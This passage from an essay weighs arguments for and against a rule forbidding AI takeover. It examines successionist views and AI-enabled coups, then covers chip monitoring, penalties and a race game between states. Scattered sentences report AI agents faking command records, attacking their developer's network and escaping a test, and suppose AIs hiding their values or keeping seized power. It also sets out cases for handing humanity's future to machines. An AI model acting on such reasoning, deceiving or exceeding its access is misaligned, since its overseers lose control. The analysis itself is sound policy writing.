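Alexander would object to being replaced even by machines that passed all his tests. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Larry Page would want to stop them. He also points out that it would be very odd to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

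The argument behind this is about rights:

1. Living people have a right not to be killed, and a right to a say in who governs them.
2. They don't lose these rights when someone wiser or happier wants to take their place.
3. A takeover without their consent would violate these rights.
4. So they may resist it, and may forbid one another to risk causing it.

The right to refuse doesn't depend on being human. If people set out to conquer a planet of intelligent machines, the machines would have it too. The charge of speciesism therefore doesn't apply, and someone who resists AI takeover can tell Singer that they too are on the side that does what is right.

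The kind machines are the hardest case for the second premise. Imperial governments often claimed to rule for their subjects' benefit. John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improved them. Mill's view is easy to condemn now, partly because colonial rule was often so bad for the people who lived under it. But the kind machines really would improve things, for example by cutting the number of children who die each year by 90%.

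A doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even to save her life. But the patient is risking only her own life, while a bad government also kills children who never agreed to be badly governed. The right to self-government is therefore weaker than a patient's right to refuse surgery, but it doesn't follow that the machines may take over. They could offer vaccines, crops and advice, and leave people free to refuse. Machines with better morals than ours would presumably try that first. Alexander similarly argues that if the aliens in the fleet want to kill humanity, they are not as superior as they think.

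The argument applies much less to a handover decided by vote. If everyone agreed to hand over control, nobody living could complain that the machines had violated their rights, but not everyone would agree. The losers of an ordinary election accept the result partly because they can win the next one, and the losers of this vote would never get another chance. A majority has no more right to give up the minority's say permanently than to risk the minority's lives. The voters' grandchildren would also live under a government they could never vote out.

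If humans hand over control to AI gradually, each step may be lawful and violate nobody's rights. This makes the handover hard to forbid by law and equally hard to condemn on grounds of rights.

### Keeping the choice open

Another argument requires no view about whether machines would make good successors. Aguirre allows that humanity may one day choose to build systems that are more like wise benefactors than tools. He thinks this should happen only once people know how to do it safely, and that the decision should be made "deliberately by humanity as a whole". The argument can be put like this:

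1. Nobody can yet tell whether machine successors would be good.
2. If humans keep control, they can hand it over later, when they know more.
3. If machines take control, humans can't take it back.
4. Waiting costs less than a permanent mistake would.
5. So humans should keep control for now.

The fourth premise depends on how confident one is and how much waiting costs. Let q be the probability that the successors would be good, G the gain if they are and L the loss if they aren't. Handing over today is worth, on average,

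qG − (1 − q)L

Suppose that waiting reveals the truth, so people hand over only to good successors, but that only a fraction d of the gain is left by then. Waiting is worth dqG, which is better than handing over today if

1 − d < ((1 − q) / q) × (L / G)

Someone who is 80% sure that the successors would be good, and who thinks the possible gain and loss are equally large, should still wait if waiting would reduce the gain by less than a quarter. At 99% confidence, waiting is worthwhile only if it would reduce the gain by less than about 1%. The case for waiting is therefore strong for anyone with serious doubts but weak for a convinced successionist.

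She also has reason to be suspicious because people seldom give up power voluntarily, and every generation could say "not yet". If she thinks humans would refuse half the time even when the successors were good, d is at most 0.5 and she should prefer to hand over now. A supporter of the rule can reply that the loss L is much larger than the gain G, because the people a bad takeover might kill are already alive and never agreed to the risk. If L is three times G, she should wait even at d = 0.5.

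A nuclear war or an engineered plague could also remove the option of a later handover as surely as a takeover would, so keeping control preserves that option only if humans don't destroy themselves first. Waiting also helps only if they use the time to find out whether machines can suffer, or whether a model's stated aims are its real ones.

### The four cases

| Case | Loyalty | Value | Rights | Keeping the choice open |
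|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip machines | Condemns it | Condemns it | Condemns it | Condemns it |
| Pattern-makers | Condemns it | Probably condemns it, unless their happiness makes up for what is lost | Condemns it | Condemns it |
| Kind machines | Condemns it, for those who feel the loyalty | Favours it | Condemns it, though less strongly if self-rule costs many lives | Condemns it only because nobody could be sure of their morals beforehand |
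| Handover by vote | Weak objection | Depends on the machines | Condemns it only on behalf of those who refuse | Condemns it if people still know too little |

People who otherwise agree are divided over the pattern-makers. A utilitarian who cares only about happiness might prefer a trillion contented pattern-makers to eight billion worried humans. *Eigenism* presents this as the dark side of utilitarianism: if digital minds are cheaper to run and easier to keep happy, the theory seems to imply that we should replace ourselves. Yudkowsky would say that endless pleasure in arranging rocks is not worth much. They disagree about what is good, which no fact about the machines would settle.

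A supporter of the takeover rule should therefore be careful with the argument from value. It is the most dramatic of the four, and it works well against a paperclip-making AI, but anyone who relies on it alone must accept takeover by the first machine that proves better than people. The arguments from rights and from keeping the choice open are safer because they don't require humans to be especially wise or good, and a successionist can accept both without giving up her hopes for the distant future.

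### Who "us" is

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI could remove this protection, because a leader with AI soldiers and officials would not need people who might refuse. The paper also warns about AI systems that are openly loyal to the head of a state or company, systems that someone has given a secret loyalty, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems.

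The leader of such a coup would be human, so the "better us than them" argument could end up helping him. Loyalty to humanity gives no clear reason to resist another human. The argument from value gives little more, because a dictator would have most of the traits that Yudkowsky wants to preserve, such as the capacity for boredom and the enjoyment of music. He might also enjoy revenge, and a cruel man with total power could create a great deal of suffering. The worst human future may therefore be worse than a universe of paperclips, which would contain no suffering.

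A human dictator who seized power in a coup would violate people's rights as much as an AI takeover would, since his subjects would not have consented to his rule either. The objection that an AI takeover could be permanent may also apply to the coup. Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors began releasing prisoners from the labour camps within weeks. But AI police would not grow old, and could keep enforcing a dictator's orders after his death.

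The definition of AI takeover leaves out a coup by people whose AI systems obey them, so a country that adopted the takeover rule would need a separate rule against such coups and would have to make sure the two didn't conflict. For example, letting only one company run the most powerful systems would make them easier to inspect, but it would also put that company's chief executive in a very good position to seize power.

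A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that human coups could lead to AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use humans to keep it under control. If the AI was misaligned, it might keep the power for itself. So a ban on human coups would also remove one of the more likely routes to AI takeover.

"Us" can also mean the people now alive or the species as a whole, and loyalty to one can conflict with loyalty to the other. A woman whose father has Alzheimer's disease may care more about him than about whether anyone is still human in ten thousand years. If a risky AI project offered a cure, her loyalty to him would be a reason to support it. Someone who defends the rule by appealing to partiality would find it hard to explain why hers is misplaced.

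The human record also counts against keeping the future in human hands. European and American ships carried about 12.5 million Africans into slavery across the Atlantic, and nearly two million died on the way. Governments starved, shot or gassed tens of millions of people in the 20th century. Animals have fared even worse under human rule. In a comment on Speaking of Research's article, the philosopher Robert Jones puts the number of vertebrates that Americans kill for food each year at 10 billion. Nearly all of them are chickens, which have no reason to want humans to stay in control, since most live for six or seven weeks in a crowded shed.

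This record is bad enough that nobody should defend the takeover rule by claiming that humans deserve to be in charge. The record is weaker evidence for putting machines in charge, because nobody knows whether they would be kinder, and the paperclip machines would not spare the chickens either. People have also corrected some of their own worst behaviour. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, after twenty years of campaigning by people who were free to publish, petition and vote. Williams points out that concern for other creatures is itself a human disposition, which is why we call it "humane", but that concern has done little for chickens so far.

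The uncomfortable case is an AI that uses force only to close slaughterhouses. People's right to govern themselves would be a better reason to fight it than "they're only chickens", but the slave states of the American South also claimed that right to defend slavery.

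## Weighing the case for machine successors

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, starts from the human record that embarrasses supporters of the takeover rule. In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), he argues that people and other living things would gain most if humans built intelligent machines and then brought about "our own extinction".

### Replacing humans with something better

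Dietrich argues that humans endanger both other species and one another. Most people would answer that we do more good than harm, but he thinks this defense would fail if engineers could build machines with our good qualities and fewer of our bad ones. He rejects the objection that such machines would feel no awe at the world because they knew they had been engineered, and so would make no art or science. He is probably right, since a biologist can explain how the peacock got its tail and still feel awe at the sight of one.

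Dietrich compares humans as they are with machines as he would like them to be. The engineers who built those machines would belong to the species he considers too dangerous to keep, and they would be working to a deadline. Their machines might not turn out as intended. OpenAI, for example, didn't intend its agents to fake records of their commands. Much of what Dietrich wants, such as closing chicken sheds, also doesn't require human extinction.

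The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), makes a more careful case:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. If people now alive can make later generations much better off at a fairly small cost to themselves, they should do it, even if that changes who is born.
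4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures instead of humans.
5. Humans could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to people now alive would be low.
6. Once such creatures are possible, we should therefore arrange our own extinction and leave our resources to them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways of replacing humanity. Instead, each generation could have fewer children than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He accepts that people may have a right to keep having natural children. He thinks replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do, but he doesn't claim that refusing would be wrong. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that we should replace all the other animals on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

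Shiller defends his principle about future generations by comparing it with our duties over climate change. Suppose a government burns coal for another fifty years because coal is cheap. The policy affects where people work and whom they marry, so by 2200 nearly everyone alive owes their existence to it. As long as their lives are worth living, the coal hasn't made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think the policy is wrong. If we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small gain, Shiller sees no good reason to deny that we should make it much better at a small sacrifice.

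He also answers some obvious objections. Doctors could try to improve humans instead, but he expects evolved bodies to be harder to repair than new ones are to design, and even improved humans would need farmland. If failure and struggle give life meaning, he says, engineers could build creatures that gamble too much or keep failing at love. If the world would be less varied without humans, he suggests that a token number could live on in small communities.

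Shiller calls it very reasonable to doubt that anyone will know when artificial minds are conscious. This doubt damages his plan more than he allows, because the plan starts only once such minds are possible, and people might be unable to tell when that is. Someone who simply multiplied probabilities by benefits might go ahead without knowing. If a world of conscious machines would be worth ten times as much as a human one, a 15% chance that the machines are conscious would be enough to favour replacement, since 0.15 × 10 = 1.5. There would then be an 85% chance that replacing humanity left nobody to enjoy the world.

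The principle about future generations matters more, though, because people would still dispute it even if a laboratory proved that machines were conscious and happy. Imagine an island whose people enjoy their lives but inherit a gene that kills them at about 60. Families on the mainland live to 85 and would like to settle the island, and nobody proposes to use force. By Shiller's reasoning, the good and decent thing would be for the islanders to have fewer and fewer children and leave the land to the mainlanders. Most people would find this advice shocking. Shiller could reply that doctors should cure the islanders instead, but the advice would be just as shocking if there were no cure.

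The coal example shows that we shouldn't ruin the world for whoever comes after us, but not that people should give up having descendants whenever someone else's would be happier. Shiller appeals to Savulescu, who thinks parents should choose the child likely to have the best life out of those they could have. But that principle covers only the choice among a couple's own possible children, so it doesn't imply that they should stay childless so that the neighbours can have more. Shiller's version would also apply to the successors, who would have to let something happier replace them as soon as they could design it.

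The claim that dying out would harm us little is also doubtful. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked people to imagine learning that all humans had become infertile. Nobody would die early, but he thought much of what people do, such as long-term cancer research, would come to seem pointless. Danaher gives Shiller some support in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He thinks that robots with a mix of human and non-human qualities could carry on human-like lives after we die, and so make our own lives more meaningful. But this is an argument for having artificial offspring, which we could do without dying out.

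### Machines as our children

Shiller's argument would be much stronger if the machines really were our children. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described them that way in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to take over from DNA as the carriers of human culture, and imagined that people might join them by letting a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer, one layer at a time. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that we should give these children every advantage and bow out when we have nothing more to contribute.

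Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, takes the idea more literally in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Your "genes" are whatever parts of you shape your own behaviour and that of your descendants.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not in DNA.
3. Engineers are giving AIs much of our culture, including laughter, friendship, law and markets, and AIs will pass it on to the AIs they build.
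4. AIs are therefore literally our descendants.
5. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, however strange those descendants are.
6. An instinct to fight AIs is therefore an evolutionary mistake.

Hanson compares people who would restrain AI to someone who would ban leaving Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber and kill the people who stayed behind. He says it makes no sense to take Earth's side against settlers who don't exist yet.

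His argument depends mostly on how he defines genes. If passing on culture makes someone an ancestor, a piano teacher with a thousand pupils has a thousand descendants. That works as a metaphor, but people who love their children don't feel the same about everyone who has learned from them. Natural selection is only a process by which some traits spread and others die out, so it gives no reason to act one way or another. Millions of people use contraception without thinking they have made a mistake.

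Even real children have no right to kill their parents or throw them out of the house. People also have more choice over machines than over children, because they can decide in advance what kind to build and whether to build any. The comparison with space settlement leaves out that the settlers would be human, so people on Earth would know roughly what to expect from them. It's also reasonable to think about a rivalry before it starts. In 1606 Virginia had no English colonists yet for anyone in London to hate, but someone might have guessed that a colony could one day fight the country that founded it.

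Hanson also thought in 2023 that companies tested and monitored AI agents so closely that a murderous one would be a sudden and radical change. Three years later, OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own network.

### Whether fear of AI is a prejudice

Hanson thinks recent progress in AI has set off an old instinct to fear strange and powerful outsiders. He has written that "hate" and "intolerance" are not overly strong words for the result. This charge differs from speciesism because Hanson is accusing people of believing false things about AIs as well as caring too little about them.

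The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs it in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans, because they expect AIs to be more likely to commit murder, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to create a worthless future.
2. Neither expectation is true.
3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

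Carlsmith thinks some differences are worth fearing. If Bob enjoys murder and you don't, you may reasonably worry when Bob gains power. He also notes that the people most afraid of AI, such as Yudkowsky, are generally willing to care about the welfare of conscious machines and don't mind that they are made of silicon. So the charge depends on whether AIs really would be more dangerous than future humans. Hanson says they wouldn't, partly because he expects AIs to be more like us than we fear. He also expects future humans to differ from us more than we hope.

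Hanson argues that AIs will resemble humans because companies will design them to fill jobs that humans do now, and because laws will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks this argument needs more support. An AI could learn to behave well in an office without sharing its colleagues' values, as many spies have done. Laws work partly because the police can arrest people who break them, so they might not work if AIs held most of the weapons.

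Carlsmith takes the point about future humans more seriously. Values have changed enormously over the centuries, and Hanson thinks competition and chance caused most of the change, while reasoning contributed little. Even without AI, people ten generations from now might have values that we would find horrifying. Carlsmith replies that if this is true, anyone who wants a good future has a reason to control it more, not less.

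Hanson asks whether we're glad that the ancient Greeks didn't stop us from having different values. We are, but that proves little, because almost any civilisation would be glad that history produced people like them, even one devoted to causing suffering. Carlsmith thinks we should first ask whether the Greeks would have been glad about the change in values if they had thought it over. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps someone could have convinced him that he was wrong. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change.

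Carlsmith is still uncomfortable with trying to control what future people value, and he is right to be, since governments that try to control their citizens' beliefs tend to jail many of them. Supporters of the takeover rule can avoid most of this difficulty, because the rule would stop people from permanently losing control but would not dictate what later generations value.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes a better point in Hanson's favor. People who fear outsiders often imagine that the outsiders are all working together. Clever people could in principle unite and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they don't see themselves as a team. AIs might not see themselves as one either, and an AI trained to catch deception might report the others. The July attack partly supports this, because some of OpenAI's agents refused to join in, but their refusal didn't stop the attack.

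### Whether succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is probably the most eminent researcher to defend machine successors in public. In a 2015 talk, he asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In 2023, he said that we should not resist succession. He later told Jacobin, in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that the light of human understanding could "go on without meat humans".

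In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons for thinking that succession is inevitable:

- Humanity has no single authority and no agreed view of how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that control will pass either to AIs or to humans whom AI has enhanced.

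These are all predictions. To draw advice from them, Sutton needs a further premise, such as "nobody should resist what is bound to happen", and hardly anyone believes that. Doctors treat pneumonia even though every patient eventually dies. The date also matters, because if machines replaced humans in 2300 instead of 2035, nearly everyone now alive could live out a normal life first.

It is not certain that a takeover rule would fail. Governments had no agreed position on ozone-destroying chemicals until they negotiated one, and in 1987 they signed a treaty to cut production. A takeover rule would be an attempt to do the same for AI. It might fail, but engineers who keep building because they assume it must fail would make failure more likely.

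*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that thinking about a dangerous technology is painful, especially for people who are helping to build it, but less so if they can see their own replacement as destiny or a heroic achievement. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that successionism is wrong. A successionist could similarly say that fear of AI spreads because people enjoy frightening stories.

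Larry Page's view is known mainly through people who heard him argue for it. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay that sums up his advice as letting the best minds win. But natural things can be bad, as smallpox was, and the better mind doesn't always win a fight. For example, a Roman soldier killed Archimedes when the Romans captured Syracuse.

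In the same essay, Sutton makes the more attractive comparison of AIs to children, and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. No decent parent would, but a child can't make a million copies of himself as an AI could, and countries do imprison adults who kill people. Sutton also said that human extinction would be OK if we were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, but somebody would have to judge whether we were.

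### Who could tell a worthy successor from a bad one

Dan Faggella, who runs a market research firm and interviews AI researchers about these questions, would accept only a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future instead of humanity. His two main criteria are that it must be conscious and that it must keep developing new abilities and forms of life, which he calls expanding "potentia". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes potentia to mean something like the spark of life.

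These two criteria would exclude an unconscious paperclip-maker, but they might not exclude a conscious conqueror that kept inventing new weapons. Faggella therefore has to rely heavily on moral value to rule out such successors.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018) when it would be reasonable to hand the future to an AI that didn't share our goals. He distinguished two reasons we might be happy with a future run by AIs. They might want what we want, or they might flourish in their own way and we might be glad for them. He took the second possibility seriously, but he thought our sympathies were a poor guide to it, since an AI could seem sympathetic whatever its real aims were. An AI might also deserve kindness without being fit to control the future.

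Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* is about how to instruct a superintelligence, but its example also illustrates another difficulty in choosing a successor. Suppose ants could shape human motives, and gave humans a strong desire to protect ants by killing anteaters. The humans set up enormous anteater farms and release the animals beside ant colonies for the satisfaction of killing them. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. If the ants had examined the humans beforehand, they would have approved of them because they hated anteaters.

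Even a test that measured the right thing would misclassify some systems. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 2,000 possible AI systems are worthy, and that a test passes 95% of the worthy ones and 10% of the others. It would pass 95 worthy systems and 190 unworthy ones, so a system that passed would be twice as likely to be unworthy as worthy. Further tests would not help much if they all depended on the same wrong theory of consciousness.

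### How common these views are

The evidence on how many people hold this view comes mostly from journalists and essayists, none of whom conducted a count. In his Wall Street Journal essay, David A. Price called it a niche position with some influential believers. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that few people hold it but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Landymore covered the essay for the news site Futurism in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. The headline exaggerates, since Sutton has defended his view openly for years and does not say he hopes for mass killing.

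Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) described an invitation-only symposium on creating a worthy successor. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed with the idea and told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports overhearing people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. But she doesn't think this is a common view, and she had lived in the city for only three weeks. She also thinks Elon Musk now accepts the idea, though he once quarrelled with Page over it. On 5 October Musk wrote on social media that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.)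 Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, says many readers took this as support for replacing humans. That is a natural reading, but one sentence is weak evidence of what Musk wants.

The label "AI successionism" also leaves out people who reject machine successors but still want "posthumans" to replace our biological species. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in Silicon Valley hold this view and hope to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds.

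Teslo found that a milder view was much more common, that humans should survive but let a benevolent AI direct society. An employee of a large AI company told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence existed. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees thought humans should safely hand over authority to AI. The company disputed this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called turning governance over to AI "a terrible idea" in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*.

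Amodei's statement is good evidence of his public position, though it can't show what his employees think. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi finds it consistent with what Amodei has said before. His more serious complaint is that most AI companies have no better plan than a handover, even though they know people don't want one. Not building superintelligence is the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad.

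### Which successionists could accept the rule

An irreversible handover would be an AI takeover even if the AI were kind and nobody died, so people who want such a handover soon would have to oppose the takeover rule. A handover that voters could really cancel the following year would not be a takeover. Page's reported advice to let the best minds win and Sutton's advice not to resist both conflict directly with the rule. Hanson would probably reject the rule too, since he thinks fear of AI has little basis and wants AIs to be free to choose what they become.

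Shiller has much less reason to object. His argument applies only once people can choose what their artificial creatures are like, and OpenAI could not even keep its agents inside a test. He also rules out replacing people by force, so an AI that seized power would not be carrying out his plan. Dietrich wants successors that are better than humans, and companies in a race are unlikely to produce those by accident. Faggella has called for international coordination so that companies don't rush to build an unworthy successor. All three could accept the rule for now, but they would have reason to oppose a permanent one. The rule would allow Danaher's artificial offspring as long as they couldn't take over.

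When an interviewer for Jacobin told Yoshua Bengio about Page's and Sutton's views, Bengio said they were playing dice with humanity's future and that "this should be criminalized". Asked what he wanted to outlaw, he named efforts to build certain kinds of AI. The takeover rule should likewise apply to what people build, not what they say. Sutton could go on lecturing about succession, but he would need the same permission as anyone else to build a system that might bring it about.

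## Enforcing the rule on companies and states

A developer who needs permission to build a dangerous system might build it without asking. Critics who say the takeover rule "cannot be enforced" may mean that nobody would see a violation, that nobody could punish the violator, or that rival countries would refuse to join. These claims need separate answers, because a government might catch every offender at home and still have no power over a laboratory abroad.

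### Whether anyone would see a violation

Training a very large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and which only a few companies can make. Inspectors can look for the chips, much as nuclear inspectors look for uranium. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, base their monitoring plan on this. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A group of states led by the United States and China would enforce the limit in four steps:

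1. They would find the chips that already exist. Intelligence agencies and police would compare sales records with compulsory reports from owners, look for buildings that use unusual amounts of electricity, listen to whistleblowers and demand inspections at short notice.
2. They would track new chips from the factory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest ones.
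3. They would move large groups of chips into monitored buildings. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. They would check what the chips were doing. Inspectors would have permanent access to the buildings and would have to distinguish training from the ordinary running of a finished model. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do part of this work.

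The cap of 16 chips leaves small laboratories alone without letting them do much harm. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 16 H100s would reach the limit after

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years without a break.

A medium-sized secret project is harder to find. A thousand H100s could reach the limit in a month, and they use roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes, so the building would look like an ordinary factory to the power company. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, which smugglers already evade. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. China had no reason to help enforce those controls, but under the treaty its police would also be looking for the missing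 chips.

Delay makes the chips harder to track. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If that industry catches up, TSMC's sales records will cover a smaller share of the world's chips.

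Monitoring also can't stop a country that breaks the rule openly. If a government expelled the inspectors and used its data centres to train a forbidden model, everyone would know within days, but the chips would already be in place and other countries might have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need ten years or more to rebuild. They decided against this because it would also stop people from using existing AI.

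So it is wrong to say that nobody could see a violation, at least for the largest training runs and for now.

### How better algorithms weaken the limits

As training methods improve, smaller and smaller groups of chips become dangerous. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. To keep the same control over what people can build, the treaty's members would have to reduce the number of chips allowed outside monitored buildings to

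16 / 3ᵗ

after t years. That is about five chips after one year, about two after two years and less than one after three. If they left the cap at 16, a model that takes those chips five years to train today would take them only 67 days after three years of progress. Ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues are not sure that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

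Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven when it arrived in 2017. That equaled close to two years of normal progress, and an inspector would have had no warning of it.

This is why the draft treaty also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs, which the treaty allows, use only methods from an approved list, since an unknown method would mean that someone had done forbidden research.

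That is a smarter check than monitoring what people write on whiteboards, but it catches only those who bring a discovery into a monitored building. It also depends on humans being the researchers. If AI systems could do the research, a government with one good model could run ten thousand copies in a single building, and inspectors would have hardly anyone to interview. Governments would then have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require much more intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains such a system. They may already be running out of time, and their plan will work less well the later governments adopt it.

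### What a penalty has to cost

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets harsh penalties, which also apply to attempts. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, a person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which they compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains this as dissolving the company, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business.

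Whether these penalties would deter a company depends on its chance of being caught. Suppose that a violation is worth 100 to the company, and that inspectors catch it with probability d. If they do, the company loses the 100 and also pays a penalty F. On average, the violation is worth

(1 − d) × 100 − d × F

so breaking the rule doesn't pay if

F > 100 × (1 − d) / d

The penalty has to be more than 100 if the chance of detection is 50%, and more than 900 if the chance is 10%.

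No penalty can cost a company more than everything it has. If the company is worth 500, dissolving it costs its owners 500, which deters them only if the chance of detection is above one in six. For a struggling start-up worth 20, the chance would have to be above five in six. The threat of dissolution therefore deters rich, established companies more than desperate rivals with little to lose, which may also be the most careless.

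Smaller fines would achieve very little. A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley, which congress.wiki reproduces, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying advanced AI without meeting its requirements. If a violation were worth $10 billion to a company and the chance of detection were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $90 billion to deter it. At the minimum rate, the fine would take nearly 250 years to reach that amount. A court could impose more than the minimum, but a company considering a violation might not expect it to.

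Prison is a better deterrent for employees, because an engineer would get only a small part of the company's gain but would serve the whole sentence. Even so, criminologists have generally found that a higher chance of being caught deters people more than a longer sentence does, so legislators might do better to pay for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A similar reward for reporting a secret training run could make an engineer rich, and anyone planning such a run would need hundreds of people to keep quiet.

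The bill would make some violations easier to prevent as well as punish. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that any company that built or sold advanced AI after the pause would need a charter from the new department. Officials could check a company's plans before it started work, as regulators do when someone applies to build a nuclear reactor.

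The threat of punishment deters violators only if they expect to live under the same courts afterwards. An executive who thinks superintelligence would make his company more powerful than the government has no reason to fear a trial. One who sincerely believes that his system is safe and will cure cancer may be willing to risk prison. Officials have to stop such people's training runs directly, for example by cutting off the power or taking the chips.

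Punishing a state is harder because no court has that kind of authority over it. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, after which countries could use "other means at their disposal". They don't name those means, but they compare them with past interventions against countries that broke arms control agreements. Some of those interventions were air strikes. In June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a reactor Iraq was building near Baghdad, and Iraq then started a larger nuclear programme in secret. Bombing a data centre could have the same result, and if the data centre belonged to China or the United States, it could start a nuclear war. Since nobody can safely punish these two countries, which matter most to the takeover rule, they would have to keep the rule because they preferred it to a race.

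### Whether a rival would hold back

Bessent says American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This is the race argument, and a simple game between two states helps show when it works.

Each state either builds superintelligence or holds back. If no takeover follows, each gets the payoff in this table:

| | The other state holds back | The other state builds |
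|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Build | 5 | 2 |

If one or both states build, an AI takeover happens with probability p. In a takeover, each state loses 20 and gets none of the payoffs in the table.

Suppose that the other state holds back. Holding back too gives a certain 3, while building gives an average of

5(1 − p) − 20p = 5 − 25p

which is less than 3 if p is above 8%. So if both states hold back and both think the risk of takeover is more than 8%, neither has a reason to start building.

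Now suppose the other state builds. Building too gives an average of 2 − 22p, and holding back gives 1 − 21p. Building is better for any p below 100%, because the rival has already created the risk of takeover, and a state that holds back also falls behind if everything goes well.

If the risk is above 8%, the game has two stable outcomes: both states hold back, or both build. At a risk of 10%, they get 3 each if they hold back and lose 0.2 each if they build. Both prefer to hold back, but each will still build if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. If the risk is below 8%, a state does better by building, no matter what its rival does, so a promise to hold back is worthless unless someone can punish a state that breaks it.

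How sure does a government have to be about its rival? If it thinks the other state will hold back with probability x, it should hold back too when

x > (1 − p) / (24p − 1)

At a 10% risk of takeover, each government has to be about 64% sure that the other isn't cheating, and at 20% only about 21% sure. This is the best argument for inspections, because they only have to make each government that confident, even if cheating remains possible.

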